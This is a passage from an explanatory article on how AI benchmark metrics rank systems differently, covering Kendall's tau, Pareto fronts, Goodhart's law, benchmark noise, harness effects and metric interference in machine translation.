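# Optimising AI systems against several evaluation metrics that disagree

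## What does it mean for metrics to disagree about which system is better?

In machine learning, a metric is a rule that assigns a number to a system, or to one of its outputs, that is meant to reflect its quality. A translation metric might compare the system's sentences with a human translator's, and a coding metric might count the programming tasks whose tests the system's code passes. Developers use these numbers to report progress and to improve their systems, by training them to score higher and keeping the versions that score best. Most systems are evaluated on many metrics, which often rank the same systems differently. When they do, the developer's choice of metric affects what kind of system gets built.

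A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and one or more metrics. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes the usual procedure: split the data into a training set and a test set, let model builders use the training set however they like, and rank their models on the test set. In practice, people use the word more loosely. Koyejo points out in *Compass and certificate* that "benchmark" can mean the tasks, the scoring rule, the public comparison, or a pass mark that triggers some decision, and many arguments about benchmarks are between people using the word in different senses.

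Nearly every metric is a proxy for a goal that nobody can measure directly. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) write the goal as a function G(s) of a system's state s, and the metric as a function M(s). Decision-makers have incomplete knowledge of G, so they act on M and hope that it rises and falls with G.

A target metric is one that developers try to raise through training, selection or search. A held-out metric is one they use only to check a system, never to train or select it. The same formula can serve as either, depending on how people use it. Koyejo borrows a roughly parallel pair of older terms from programme evaluation. These are formative evaluation, which happens during development and helps to improve what is being evaluated, and summative evaluation, which happens at the end and judges whether it works. According to Koyejo, problems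 start when someone takes a number used for one purpose and uses it for the other without checking that it is suitable. This can happen unnoticed, as when a developer looks at a held-out score every week and changes course when it drops, and so begins to select on it.

A composite score is one number computed from several metrics. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) distinguishes composites that combine the scores themselves from those that rank the systems on each task and then combine the rankings.

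### Counting the disagreements

Two metrics disagree about which system is better when they rank the systems in a different order, so they can give very different scores and still agree. Some evidence suggests that rankings are also more stable than scores. Koyejo recalls a 2019 experiment in which researchers built a new test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models kept almost the same order. The Max Planck essay calls rankings, rather than scores, the main scientific product of benchmarks. It adds that the stability of rankings does not extend to benchmarks that combine many tasks to rank language models.

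Take four systems and two metrics, with invented scores:

| System | Metric 1 | Metric 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 |
| B | 74 | 68 |
| C | 65 | 40 |
| D | 58 | 52 |

Metric 1 orders them A, B, C, D. Metric 2 orders them B, A, D, C. Kendall's rank correlation, written τ (tau) and named after the statistician Maurice Kendall, turns the amount of agreement into a number by going through the systems two at a time. Four systems make six pairs. Both metrics put A above C, A above D, B above C and B above D, so they agree on four pairs. They disagree on A against B and on C against D. Then

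τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs = (4 − 2) / 6 ≈ 0.33.

Identical orders give 1, exactly reversed orders give −1, and a value of 0 means that the metrics agree on as many pairs as they disagree on. (Ties need a correction, which the example avoids.)

τ is a useful summary, but it treats every pair alike, and someone who has to pick a system does not. Suppose Metric 2 had ordered the systems A, D, B, C. It would again disagree with Metric 1 on two pairs, B against D and C against D, so τ would again be 0.33. But now both metrics put A first and there is nothing to argue about. The opposite can happen too. If two metrics rank ten systems identically except that they swap the top two, they agree on 44 pairs out of 45, τ is about 0.96, and they still name different winners.

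### Dominance and the Pareto front

One way to choose between systems is to check whether one dominates the other, meaning that it scores at least as well on every metric and better on at least one. For quantities such as time or cost, "better" means lower. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for its flagship model, reports that Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer-use tasks, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. If those figures are right, Astra dominates Sol on this benchmark, so choosing between them doesn't require deciding how many percentage points a minute is worth.

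The Pareto front is the set of systems that no other system dominates. In the invented table, A and B each beat C and D on both metrics. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so the front consists of A and B.

Now suppose a developer has to pick one of the four systems and cares only about these two metrics. Any rule that rewards a higher score on each metric will rank a system above the ones it dominates, so C and D cannot win. The metrics' disagreement about C and D therefore doesn't affect the choice, but their disagreement about A and B does. With a weighted average of the two scores, for example, A wins if Metric 1 carries more than 4/7 of the weight (about 57%), and B wins if it carries less.

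This conclusion depends on the assumption that the developer cares about nothing else. If D is by far the cheapest system to run, counting cost as a third metric puts D on the front. A developer who wants a starting point for further search, rather than a finished product, may also have good reasons to keep a dominated system.

Real scores behave similarly. OpenAI's announcement lists results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, with tools allowed. Four models have scores on both: OpenAI's Astra and three Claude models from its competitor Anthropic.

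| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 57.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 65.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 44.5% | 63.8% |

Astra comes first on one benchmark and last on the other. The two benchmarks agree on only two of the six pairs, which makes τ −0.33. One of the four disagreements, Opus 5 against Fable 5, rests on a gap of 0.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam. If a rerun reversed that gap, τ would rise to 0, because τ is coarse with only four systems. The Pareto front would still consist of Astra and Fable 5.1, because Fable 5.1 beats both of the other Claude models on both benchmarks.

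Even this should be held loosely, because the table is a developer's own comparison of its product with a competitor's. OpenAI also states that the scores are "the maximum at any effort", where effort is a setting for how much work a model puts into a task. The two numbers in a row may therefore come from different settings, and there may be no single configuration of the model that achieves both. The same announcement includes a composite, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, on which Fable 5.1 scores highest of these four at 65.7 and Astra lowest at 61.2. The index also draws on other tests, so its ranking can differ from Terminal-Bench's without contradicting it. Still, a buyer would rank Astra below Opus 5 using only the composite, but above it using only the Terminal-Bench column.

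### Where a metric enters development

A buyer comparing finished models uses a metric once, at the end. Developers use metrics much earlier and far more often. There are five main points at which a metric can steer a system:

- Data selection. The developer scores candidate training documents or example answers, and keeps those above some threshold.
- Training reward. In reinforcement learning the system produces outputs, the metric scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the system's internal parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.
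- Choice among outputs. The system generates n candidate answers to one request and the metric picks which one the user sees. Researchers call this best-of-n selection.
- Choice among checkpoints. Developers save copies of a model as training goes along, called checkpoints, and release the copy that scores best.
- Automated search over prompts or programs. A search algorithm proposes variants of the instructions given to a model, or of the code around it, scores them all, keeps the best and derives new variants from those.

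Manheim and Garrabrant argue that a proxy's side effects depend on how hard someone optimises for it, so it matters that these five differ a good deal in optimisation pressure.

Part of the difference comes from the number of candidates. If scores follow a bell curve and the candidates are independent, the best of 10 will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. For a developer choosing among a dozen checkpoints from a single training run, the gap is near the low end of this range, and the similarity between neighbouring checkpoints reduces it further. A prompt search can easily test thousands of variants.

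A bigger difference is probably whether the results feed back into the next round. A data filter, a choice among checkpoints and best-of-n selection can only pick from what already exists. Manheim and Garrabrant's basic model works this way. The decision-maker permits the states in which M(s) is at least some cut-off c, and applies more pressure by raising c. Manheim and Garrabrant mention evolutionary selection as a separate case, in which each generation of candidates is derived from the previous generation's winners. Prompt search works like that, and training on a reward has a similar effect, because each update changes the system that produces the next batch of outputs. Over many rounds, these methods can reach outputs that the original system would practically never have produced.

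The effects also last for different lengths of time. Best-of-n selection leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so a developer who comes to distrust the metric can replace it right away. A training reward changes the parameters directly. Data selection changes them indirectly, since the metric scores the documents and the model may or may not learn the features that scored well. These differences don't give a strict ranking of the five, because best-of-n with a very large n could well optimise more strongly for the metric than a short training run.

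Metrics also influence the whole field, though more slowly. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, describe benchmarks as the "iron rule" of machine learning because the case for a new algorithm depends largely on beating the best existing score. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) gives an early example. In 1987, a US defence research agency's speech recognition benchmark showed that the leading AI methods could not outperform simpler statistical ones, and the result contributed to a long period of little interest and funding. So even a team that never trains on a benchmark uses methods that other people selected with it.

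### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, which comes from monetary policy, is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target. *Competition and Credit Control* (2014), by the economist Charles Goodhart, recalls that in 1971 the Bank of England, where he was an adviser, set out to replace direct controls on banks with market mechanisms such as interest rates. In the same years, central banks were adopting targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to target whichever measure of money had the steadiest past relationship to national income. By 1975, according to *Goodhart's law* (2018), a retrospective on a central-banking blog, many of these relationships had broken down, and in most countries the breakdown was worst for the measure chosen as the target. Goodhart told a Reserve Bank of Australia conference that year that any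 stable pattern found in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He later called this a throwaway remark, as Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups* reports. The shorter versions come from other people writing about accountability. *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (Hoskin, 1996) has "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The version most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is by the anthropologist Strathern (1997).

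Heavy use tends to ruin a measure, but it doesn't always. For years, vision researchers tried out new model designs on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and scaled up whatever did well. More than 15,000 papers report results on it. Yet according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay, CIFAR-10 still ranks popular models in largely the same order as ImageNet does.

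When metrics disagree, a developer has to decide what the optimiser should raise. One option is to train on whichever metric has tracked human judgement best so far. Central banks made a similar choice in the 1970s when they picked the measure with the best record to steer by, though that record dated from before anyone was steering by it. Another option is to combine the metrics into a composite, which requires someone to choose the weights. The developer can also keep the metrics separate and search for the whole Pareto front, or raise one metric while requiring the others to reach minimum values. These choices can lead to quite different systems, even from the same starting model and metrics.

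## Why do metrics rank the same systems differently?

Two metrics can rank the same systems differently for four reasons. The tests may be too small to separate close systems, so that luck decides the order. The testers may have used different set-ups. One model may have had more practice at one kind of test during training. Or the metrics may measure different things. A larger test reduces luck, a common set-up removes differences in conditions, and equal practice removes differences in preparation. The developer has to decide what matters more only when the metrics measure different things. A team that chooses weights for the metrics before checking the other three causes may be giving weight to noise.

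### Chance

Suppose model A would get 71% of all possible questions of some kind right, and model B 69%. Someone tests each model on its own random sample of 200 questions. The standard deviation of each score is about

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 3.2 percentage points,

and the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores is √2 times that, or about 4.6 points. The true gap of 2 points is only 0.44 of a standard deviation, so the worse model comes out ahead about one time in three.

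If a second team repeats the exercise with new questions of the same kind, the two tests will rank these two models differently about 44% of the time, even though both measure the same ability. This is the probability that exactly one test gets the order wrong (2 × 0.33 × 0.67 ≈ 0.44).

Cutting the risk of a wrong order on one test to 5% would take about 2,800 questions per model. Giving both models the same questions also helps, because an unusually hard batch then lowers both scores. The benefit can be modest, though. If the correlation between the two models' right and wrong answers is 0.5, the risk with 200 shared questions is still about 27%.

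*STRABLE* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for machine learning on tables that contain text, derives the expected Kendall's τ between two independent benchmarks of equal size. The expected τ approaches 1 as the benchmarks grow, and does so faster when the gaps between models are wide and the evaluation noise is small.

Many popular benchmarks are small. GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, has only 198 questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of developers, tested OpenAI's gpt-oss model on it with different prompts and temperatures (settings that control how random a model's output is). The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant. Scores varied over a similar range even when the implementation stayed the same. For comparison, the top two models in the Terminal-Bench column quoted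 earlier are 2.1 points apart.

Two metrics can also appear to disagree by chance, depending on which models are tested. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compares two safety benchmarks for AI agents, AgentHarm and R-Judge, using specificity for R-Judge, which is the share of harmless cases that a model correctly leaves unflagged. Across the first seven models, the rank correlation between AgentHarm scores and R-Judge specificity was −0.64, which looks like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. Across 18 models it was +0.02. Random rankings of seven models produce a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.64 about one time in seven, so the early result was not strong evidence of a trade-off.

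Sometimes the reason metrics disagree is not yet known. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) ranks nine models with eight tools for measuring social bias. The tools' agreement, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.07 on a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. Random rankings would average 0.12. The study doesn't establish whether each tool is too noisy to separate such similar models or whether the tools measure different things. Repeating each audit with new test items would help to decide, because a tool that can't reproduce its own ranking is unlikely to match another tool's.

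### Test conditions

A benchmark score reflects both a model and the software around it. For tasks that take many steps, this software, called a scaffold or harness, gives the model its instructions and tools, passes its actions to the test environment and returns the results. Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, changed scores by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. Differences of that size can easily change the rankings on a leaderboard where each developer used its own scaffold.

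The company that hosts a model also affects its score, particularly for open models, which many companies offer. Epoch AI ran several of them on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, and every model's score varied between providers. Some providers cut answers short or returned empty ones. Others rejected requests because of rate limits, and one did not receive the setting for how much the model should reason, so all three levels performed alike. Epoch AI calls the scaffold the biggest influence on performance in one part of its analysis and the provider the biggest in another, so the analysis probably shouldn't be used to rank the causes. It also counted requests that still failed after retries as wrong answers, which it does not normally do when it publishes scores. This is a reasonable way to measure how much trouble providers cause, but it makes the differences larger than they would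 be on a carefully run leaderboard.

Providers were noticeably worse at serving a newer model, GLM-4.6, than the more established Qwen3. Evaluators want results as soon as a model comes out, when faulty hosting is most likely to lower its score. The same two models could therefore swap places in the rankings a few weeks later without either changing.

Set-up doesn't always matter this much. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found no significant difference between its own GPQA scores for top models and the scores their developers reported. This is mildly reassuring about simple question-and-answer tests, but GPQA has so few questions that a real difference of a few points could go unnoticed.

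A much larger effect appeared in September 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an analysis by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, using features designed by the model's developer.

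The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings, but the full results allow a comparison at the same setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum reasoning effort, Astra scores almost 36 points higher in the Provider Adapter than in the Standard harness. Even with no reasoning effort, its Provider Adapter score is 34 points above its maximum-effort score in the Standard harness. The order of the effort settings also differs between the two harnesses, but the Provider Adapter scores are all near the top of the scale and within about 3 points of one another, so their order probably means little.

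ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to find out what a model can do with the tools its developer built. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra got 62.7%. Astra is still far ahead, but by a factor of 8 rather than 13. Sol would very likely have gained from a different harness too, since OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported in July that Sol's score tripled when it retained its reasoning and compressed long conversations.

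The code that extracts a model's answers can also affect its ranking. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examines two cybersecurity benchmarks, CTI-Bench and AthenaBench, which both test models on scoring the severity of software vulnerabilities and identifying attackers. Their rankings of the same ten models have a τ of only 0.29 on vulnerability scoring and 0.24 on identifying attackers, and at least one model moves by five places. The benchmarks use incompatible rules to extract answers, treat alternative names for attackers differently and use different scoring methods. The study shows only that these differences coincide with the disagreement, and with just ten models, chance may contribute. Rescoring the same stored answers under both sets of rules would be an easy way to test whether the rules cause the disagreement.

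### Unequal preparation for the test

Models can also differ in how much they have been trained for the task a test measures. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, use the term "training on the test task" for techniques that put data relevant to a task into a language model's pretraining, the first stage in which it learns from large amounts of text. This differs from training on the test data, where the model sees the actual questions and can memorise the answers. A developer who wants a model to be good at school mathematics has good reason to include many school mathematics problems, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say explicitly that this is not malpractice.

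One family of models may look better than another only because its developer trained it on more material resembling the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose fine-tuning every model (training it a little further) on the same task-relevant data before the test. When they did this, most reported cases of emergent behaviour, where an ability seems to appear suddenly in larger models, largely vanished.

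Rankings may have held up so well on ImageNet partly because vision researchers usually trained their models on the same training set. Language model developers, by contrast, each choose their own training data and often keep it secret.

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) tested whether equal preparation would also make different benchmarks agree. The researchers took 61 models from six families, each with at most 14 billion parameters, and 24 benchmarks covering areas such as mathematics, medicine and commonsense reasoning. They first ranked the models on every benchmark without further training. Then they fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each benchmark's training data, which gave 1,464 fine-tuned models, and ranked these copies on the benchmark's test questions. For each benchmark, every model got the same data and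 the same range of training settings, and the researchers used a separate validation set to choose which fine-tuned version to keep.

| Average Kendall's τ between benchmarks | Models as they were | After equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| All 276 pairs of benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Natural Questions Open with all others | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Within language understanding | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Within mathematics (one pair) | 0.55 | 0.84 |

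Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks with a τ of 0.52 rank 24% of model pairs in opposite order, and at a τ of 0.76 this falls to 12%, so equal preparation removed about half of the disagreement.

Fine-tuning seems to reveal an order that already existed among the models, rather than creating agreement between rankings by making the models artificially alike. Zhang and colleagues have fairly good evidence for this, based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. They measured it on texts from 2025, which the models could not have seen in training. For base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, the perplexity ranking before any fine-tuning matched the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning with an average τ of 0.78. For instruction-tuned models the average was only 0.51. Zhang and colleagues attribute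 the lower figure to instruction tuning, which tends to improve benchmark scores while making models worse at predicting ordinary text.

The result is limited because the models were small by current standards and the method requires access that some commercial developers don't readily give. The method also needs training data, which many newer benchmarks lack. Zhang and colleagues left out six benchmarks that behaved oddly during fine-tuning, for example because more than a fifth of the models failed to improve, and equal preparation may help least on these. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) avoids the need for training data by using reinforcement learning at test time, and brings the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, substantially closer together.

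Whether to correct for preparation depends on how the model will be used. Zhang and colleagues describe their rankings as measuring potential, meaning how good a model can become once someone adapts it. A company choosing a model to fine-tune needs to know this. Somebody who will use the model as it comes gets whatever preparation it already has, so the ranking without fine-tuning is the relevant one for them, as long as the test resembles their own work.

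### Benchmarks that measure different things

Two benchmarks can have the same label and still test different skills. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that searches more than 20 benchmark collections for test questions matching a purpose the user types in, such as answering questions about Hinduism.

Diddee and colleagues tested whether such questions lead to the same conclusions as a dedicated test. They chose purposes that already had a dedicated test, and kept only those for which human annotators had rated the retrieved questions, on average, at least partially relevant. They ranked eight models on the dedicated test and again on the questions the tool had found elsewhere. Because small sets of questions give unstable rankings anyway, they also measured how well random subsets of the dedicated test, about the same size as the retrieved set, reproduced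 the full ranking. The gap between the subsets' agreement with the full ranking and the retrieved questions' agreement with it shows how much disagreement is left after allowing for sample size.

The gap was small for some purposes and large for others, and in some cases the order of the models reversed. The top models on a multiple-choice test of knowledge about Hinduism could fall almost to the bottom on HellaSwag questions about the same religion, which ask for the right continuation of a passage. Inspecting the questions suggested several explanations. Sometimes the format or scoring rule differed, as in the Hinduism example. Sometimes the questions tested different skills. One "puzzle-solving" question asks the model to count coloured objects on a desk, while another asks for advice on starting a crossword. And some questions test knowledge directly, such as by asking for a short program,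 while others require the model to apply it in context, such as by helping someone through a coding interview.

This is good evidence that small samples don't explain all of the disagreement. It is weaker evidence that the rest reflects real differences in skill, because the eight models came from several families and Diddee and colleagues did not prepare them equally for the tests. A model that had seen many multiple-choice tests in training would do better on the multiple-choice version.

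In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison of 56 benchmarks across 53 models, and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure. Benchmarks for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge agreed about as well across concepts as within them. Safety benchmarks often disagreed even when they were meant to measure the same concept, and the correlations for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content were often near zero or negative.

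Sharing a format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than testing the same concept did. Desai and colleagues sorted benchmarks into multiple-choice tests, written answers that must match a label exactly, and written answers that another language model judges. In a regression on format and concept, sharing a format had about twice the effect of sharing a concept (0.275 against 0.138). So two metrics may agree because the same kind of judge scores both, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that either measures what its name suggests.

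BBQ is a common test of social bias, but its scores may also depend on how well a model reasons. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may pick John, but so may a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlates more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. A developer who uses BBQ to reduce bias could therefore see the score improve mainly because the model has become better at reading.

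Refusal and over-refusal benchmarks disagree by design. Refusal benchmarks reward a model for declining harmful requests, and researchers introduced over-refusal benchmarks to catch models that also decline harmless ones. Desai and colleagues found that models scoring higher on refusal tend to score lower on over-refusal. A model that declined everything would get full marks for refusal and none for over-refusal. More questions and better test conditions will not remove this conflict, because a developer has to decide how much over-refusal to accept in order to decline more harmful requests.

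### Why one factor can explain most scores without settling the order

Benchmark scores mostly rise and fall together, a well-supported finding that seems hard to reconcile with these disagreements. The usual tool for studying this is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, one component explained 70% of the variation before fine-tuning and 86% after. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* reports a single component that explains 95.25% of the variation in its cybersecurity scores, even though pairs of tasks meant to measure the same skill rank the models so differently. Results like these are the basis for indices that give each model a single capability number fitted across many benchmarks, such as the one in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025).

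The two findings are more compatible than they look, because a large share of variance leaves more room for disagreement than most people would guess. Suppose one common factor accounts for 70% of the variation in each benchmark, and the rest is specific to that benchmark. Two benchmarks will then have a correlation of about 0.7. If the scores follow a bell curve, this corresponds to

τ = (2/π) × arcsin(0.7) ≈ 0.49,

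which is close to the 0.52 that Zhang and colleagues measured before fine-tuning. In other words, a factor that explains 70% of the variation is about what one should expect to see when benchmarks disagree on a quarter of all pairs. The formula is only a rough guide. For 86% it gives 0.66, where the measured value was 0.76, and for 95% it gives about 0.8, far above what the cybersecurity pairs show. A single percentage for a whole table of scores can hide a few pairs of tasks that agree badly.

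Which models someone compares matters even more. If general ability has a standard deviation of 20 points across a group of models, and each benchmark adds a specific strength or weakness with a standard deviation of 5 points, general ability explains 94% of the variation in scores. Two models 20 points apart in general ability will almost never swap places, but two models 2 points apart will come out in the wrong order on 39% of benchmarks, and any two benchmarks will rank them differently nearly half the time. The common factor comes mostly from the wide gaps between weak and strong models, whereas developers and buyers usually choose between models of similar ability.

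The evidence for a common factor also comes mainly from capability tests. *Safety, or Just Capability?* finds a median correlation of only 0.22 between its agent-safety benchmarks, although it warns that 18 models are too few to draw conclusions about underlying factors.

A common factor can also reflect something other than a single ability. Zhang and colleagues found that their first component rises with the amount of computing power used in pretraining. Models trained with more computing power tend to be better at most things, so their scores in algebra and medicine would rise together even if the two skills were unrelated. Similarly, older children are both taller and better at reading, but practising reading won't make a child taller. A developer therefore can't tell from a correlation across existing models whether training directly for one score will also raise the other.

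## What happens to the other metrics when a system is optimised for one?

Researchers have to optimise a system for one metric and then score it on the others, because correlations across existing models can't show the effect of optimisation. Machine translation and speech enhancement suit these experiments because researchers in both fields have many automatic metrics and regularly ask people to judge the output.

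### Choosing translations by one metric

Lexical translation metrics compare a translation's text with a human translator's version, called the reference. BLEU counts matching sequences of words, and chrF counts matching sequences of characters. Neural metrics are models trained to predict human ratings. COMET and BLEURT need a reference, CometKiwi does not, and xCOMET and MetricX can work with or without one.

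A translation system can use a metric to choose among its own candidate translations. If the metric needs a reference, the system can let the candidates serve as references for one another, in a procedure called minimum Bayes risk decoding:

1. The model generates a pool of candidates for one sentence, for example 20, by sampling at random from the translations it considers likely.
2. The metric scores each candidate as if each of the others in turn were the reference.
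3. The system averages every candidate's scores.
4. It outputs the candidate with the highest average.

In symbols, for a source sentence x, a pool of n candidates and a metric M, the system picks the candidate h that maximises

(1/(n − 1)) × Σ M(x, h, h′), summed over all other candidates h′.

Suppose there are three candidates, and the metric gives A and B a score of 80 against each other, A and C 60, and B and C 50. The averages are 70 for A, 65 for B and 55 for C, so the system outputs A. The procedure looks for the translation closest to a consensus, and the metric defines closeness. (In statistics, "risk" means expected loss, and picking the highest expected score minimises it.)

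Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, applied this procedure to Tower-v2-7B, a language model specialised in translation. They used test sentences from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, and pools of 20 candidates. Their baseline was greedy decoding, where the model simply writes the most probable next piece of text at every step. These are some of the results for English to Chinese:

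| Metric | Greedy | Chosen by COMET | Chosen by BLEURT | Chosen by chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 87.22 | 88.38 | 87.06 | 87.15 |
| BLEURT | 72.89 | 72.55 | 74.33 | 72.78 |
| CometKiwi | 81.23 | 81.95 | 81.65 | 81.16 |
| xCOMET, with reference | 87.27 | 87.95 | 87.61 | 86.76 |
| MetricX, with reference (lower is better) | 1.40 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| chrF | 43.23 | 39.75 | 38.91 | 43.45 |
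| BLEU | 44.46 | 40.21 | 39.14 | 43.97 |

Choosing by COMET raised COMET by more than a point and improved most of the other neural metrics, while chrF and BLEU fell by about 4 points each. Choosing by BLEURT had much the same effect, though choosing by either COMET or BLEURT slightly lowered the other. Choosing by chrF barely changed anything. Choosing by BLEU slightly lowered even BLEU, to 44.34. This can happen because the procedure rewards agreement with the other candidates, while the final score measures agreement with a human's translation. With 50 candidates, choosing by BLEU raised BLEU to 45.49.

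English to Chinese was the most extreme of the four translation directions in the study. In the other three, choosing translations by either COMET or BLEURT raised the other's score, and choosing by COMET lowered chrF by only 0.9 to 1.3 points. Choosing by a language model judge had similar effects to choosing by a neural metric. On Chinese to English, choosing by the judge Prometheus 2 raised its own rating from 3.54 to 4.06 and lowered COMET from 81.58 to 80.78.

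Pombal and colleagues also measured how well the metrics agree on individual English to Chinese translations, but those correlations would have predicted these results poorly. COMET's rank correlation was 0.67 with chrF and only 0.56 with CometKiwi, yet choosing by COMET lowered chrF and raised CometKiwi. BLEURT also fell, although it had the highest correlation with COMET, at 0.75.

The drop in chrF and BLEU could reflect different wording rather than worse translation, since both metrics penalise a good translation that uses different words from the reference. Part of the drop could also come from sampling, whichever metric did the choosing, because a randomly sampled translation usually matches the reference less closely than the greedy baseline does. A random pick from the same pool would have been a useful second baseline.

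### Filtering training data by one metric

Metrics can also influence a system earlier, through its training data. Pombal and colleagues took a pool of 10 million translated sentence pairs and trained copies of Gemma-2B, a small general language model, on 80,000 pairs each. One copy got a random sample. The others each got the pairs scored highest by a version of CometKiwi, xCOMET or MetricX that needs no reference translation. The three metrics' highest-scoring pairs were almost entirely different.

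Filtering by CometKiwi improved all nine metrics in all four translation directions. On English to Chinese, it raised CometKiwi from 67.79 to 72.99, COMET from 76.78 to 79.28, chrF from 24.36 to 26.57 and BLEU from 21.70 to 26.16.

A likely explanation for the difference is that the sentence pairs varied much more in quality than the 20 candidates did. A random sample from a large collection of translated text contains a lot of bad translations, and filtering with any reasonable metric will remove many of them. The 20 candidates all came from a strong translation model, so there were fewer plain errors to remove, and the choice depended more on each metric's biases. Gentler selection can't explain the difference, because the filter kept only 0.8% of the pool, while choosing one candidate out of 20 keeps 5%.

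Filtering isn't always safe, though, because a metric that scores individual training examples well doesn't necessarily produce a good training set. On English to German, the model trained on data selected with xCOMET scored 2.6 points higher on xCOMET (with reference) than the one trained on random data, but its chrF fell from 50.75 to 39.61 and its COMET from 69.34 to 65.46. The model trained on data selected with CometKiwi scored higher than the xCOMET-filtered model even on xCOMET. On German to English, filtering by MetricX made the MetricX score worse.

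### Why a related metric is a poor check

Pombal and colleagues call this problem metric interference, which means using the same metric, or a related one, both to build a system and to evaluate it. They distinguish direct interference, where the metric is used to choose among finished outputs, from indirect interference, where it affects the model's parameters through the training data or reward. They expected direct interference to distort evaluation more, and the results of their two experiments mostly support this.

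Averages over a whole test set can hide what happens to individual sentences, so one study compared two ways of improving on Tower-v2-7B's greedy translations. The first used Tower-v2-70B, which is ten times larger, so the improvement didn't depend on any metric. The second kept the small model and used COMET to choose among its translations. With the larger model, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction on more than 70% of sentences. With COMET selection, they did so on about 63%. On roughly a third of all sentences, COMET rose while chrF fell, and this minority accounts for the disagreement between the averages.

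COMET scores also became inflated. Sentences whose chrF hadn't changed gained almost 2 COMET points on average. According to earlier research that Pombal and colleagues cite, a gap of that size between two ordinary systems would mean people prefer the higher-scoring one about 95% of the time. That estimate no longer holds when COMET is used to choose the translations.

Optimising for one neural metric can still inflate another, even though evaluating with a different neural metric is a common precaution. Choosing by BLEURT inflated COMET relative to chrF in a similar way, though less strongly. Neural metrics have similar designs and are trained on similar human ratings, so they are likely to have some errors in common. If COMET overrates a certain kind of fluent mistranslation, BLEURT may well do so too.

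Human scores are needed to distinguish inflated COMET scores from real gains that chrF misses. WMT's 2024 competition provided human scores for a Tower-v2-70B entry that used COMET to choose its translations. For English-to-Chinese translation, Pombal and colleagues compared this entry and GPT-4, which human judges rated best, with four weaker systems that hadn't used COMET. COMET's scores for the Tower entry were distorted relative to the human scores, as they had been relative to chrF.

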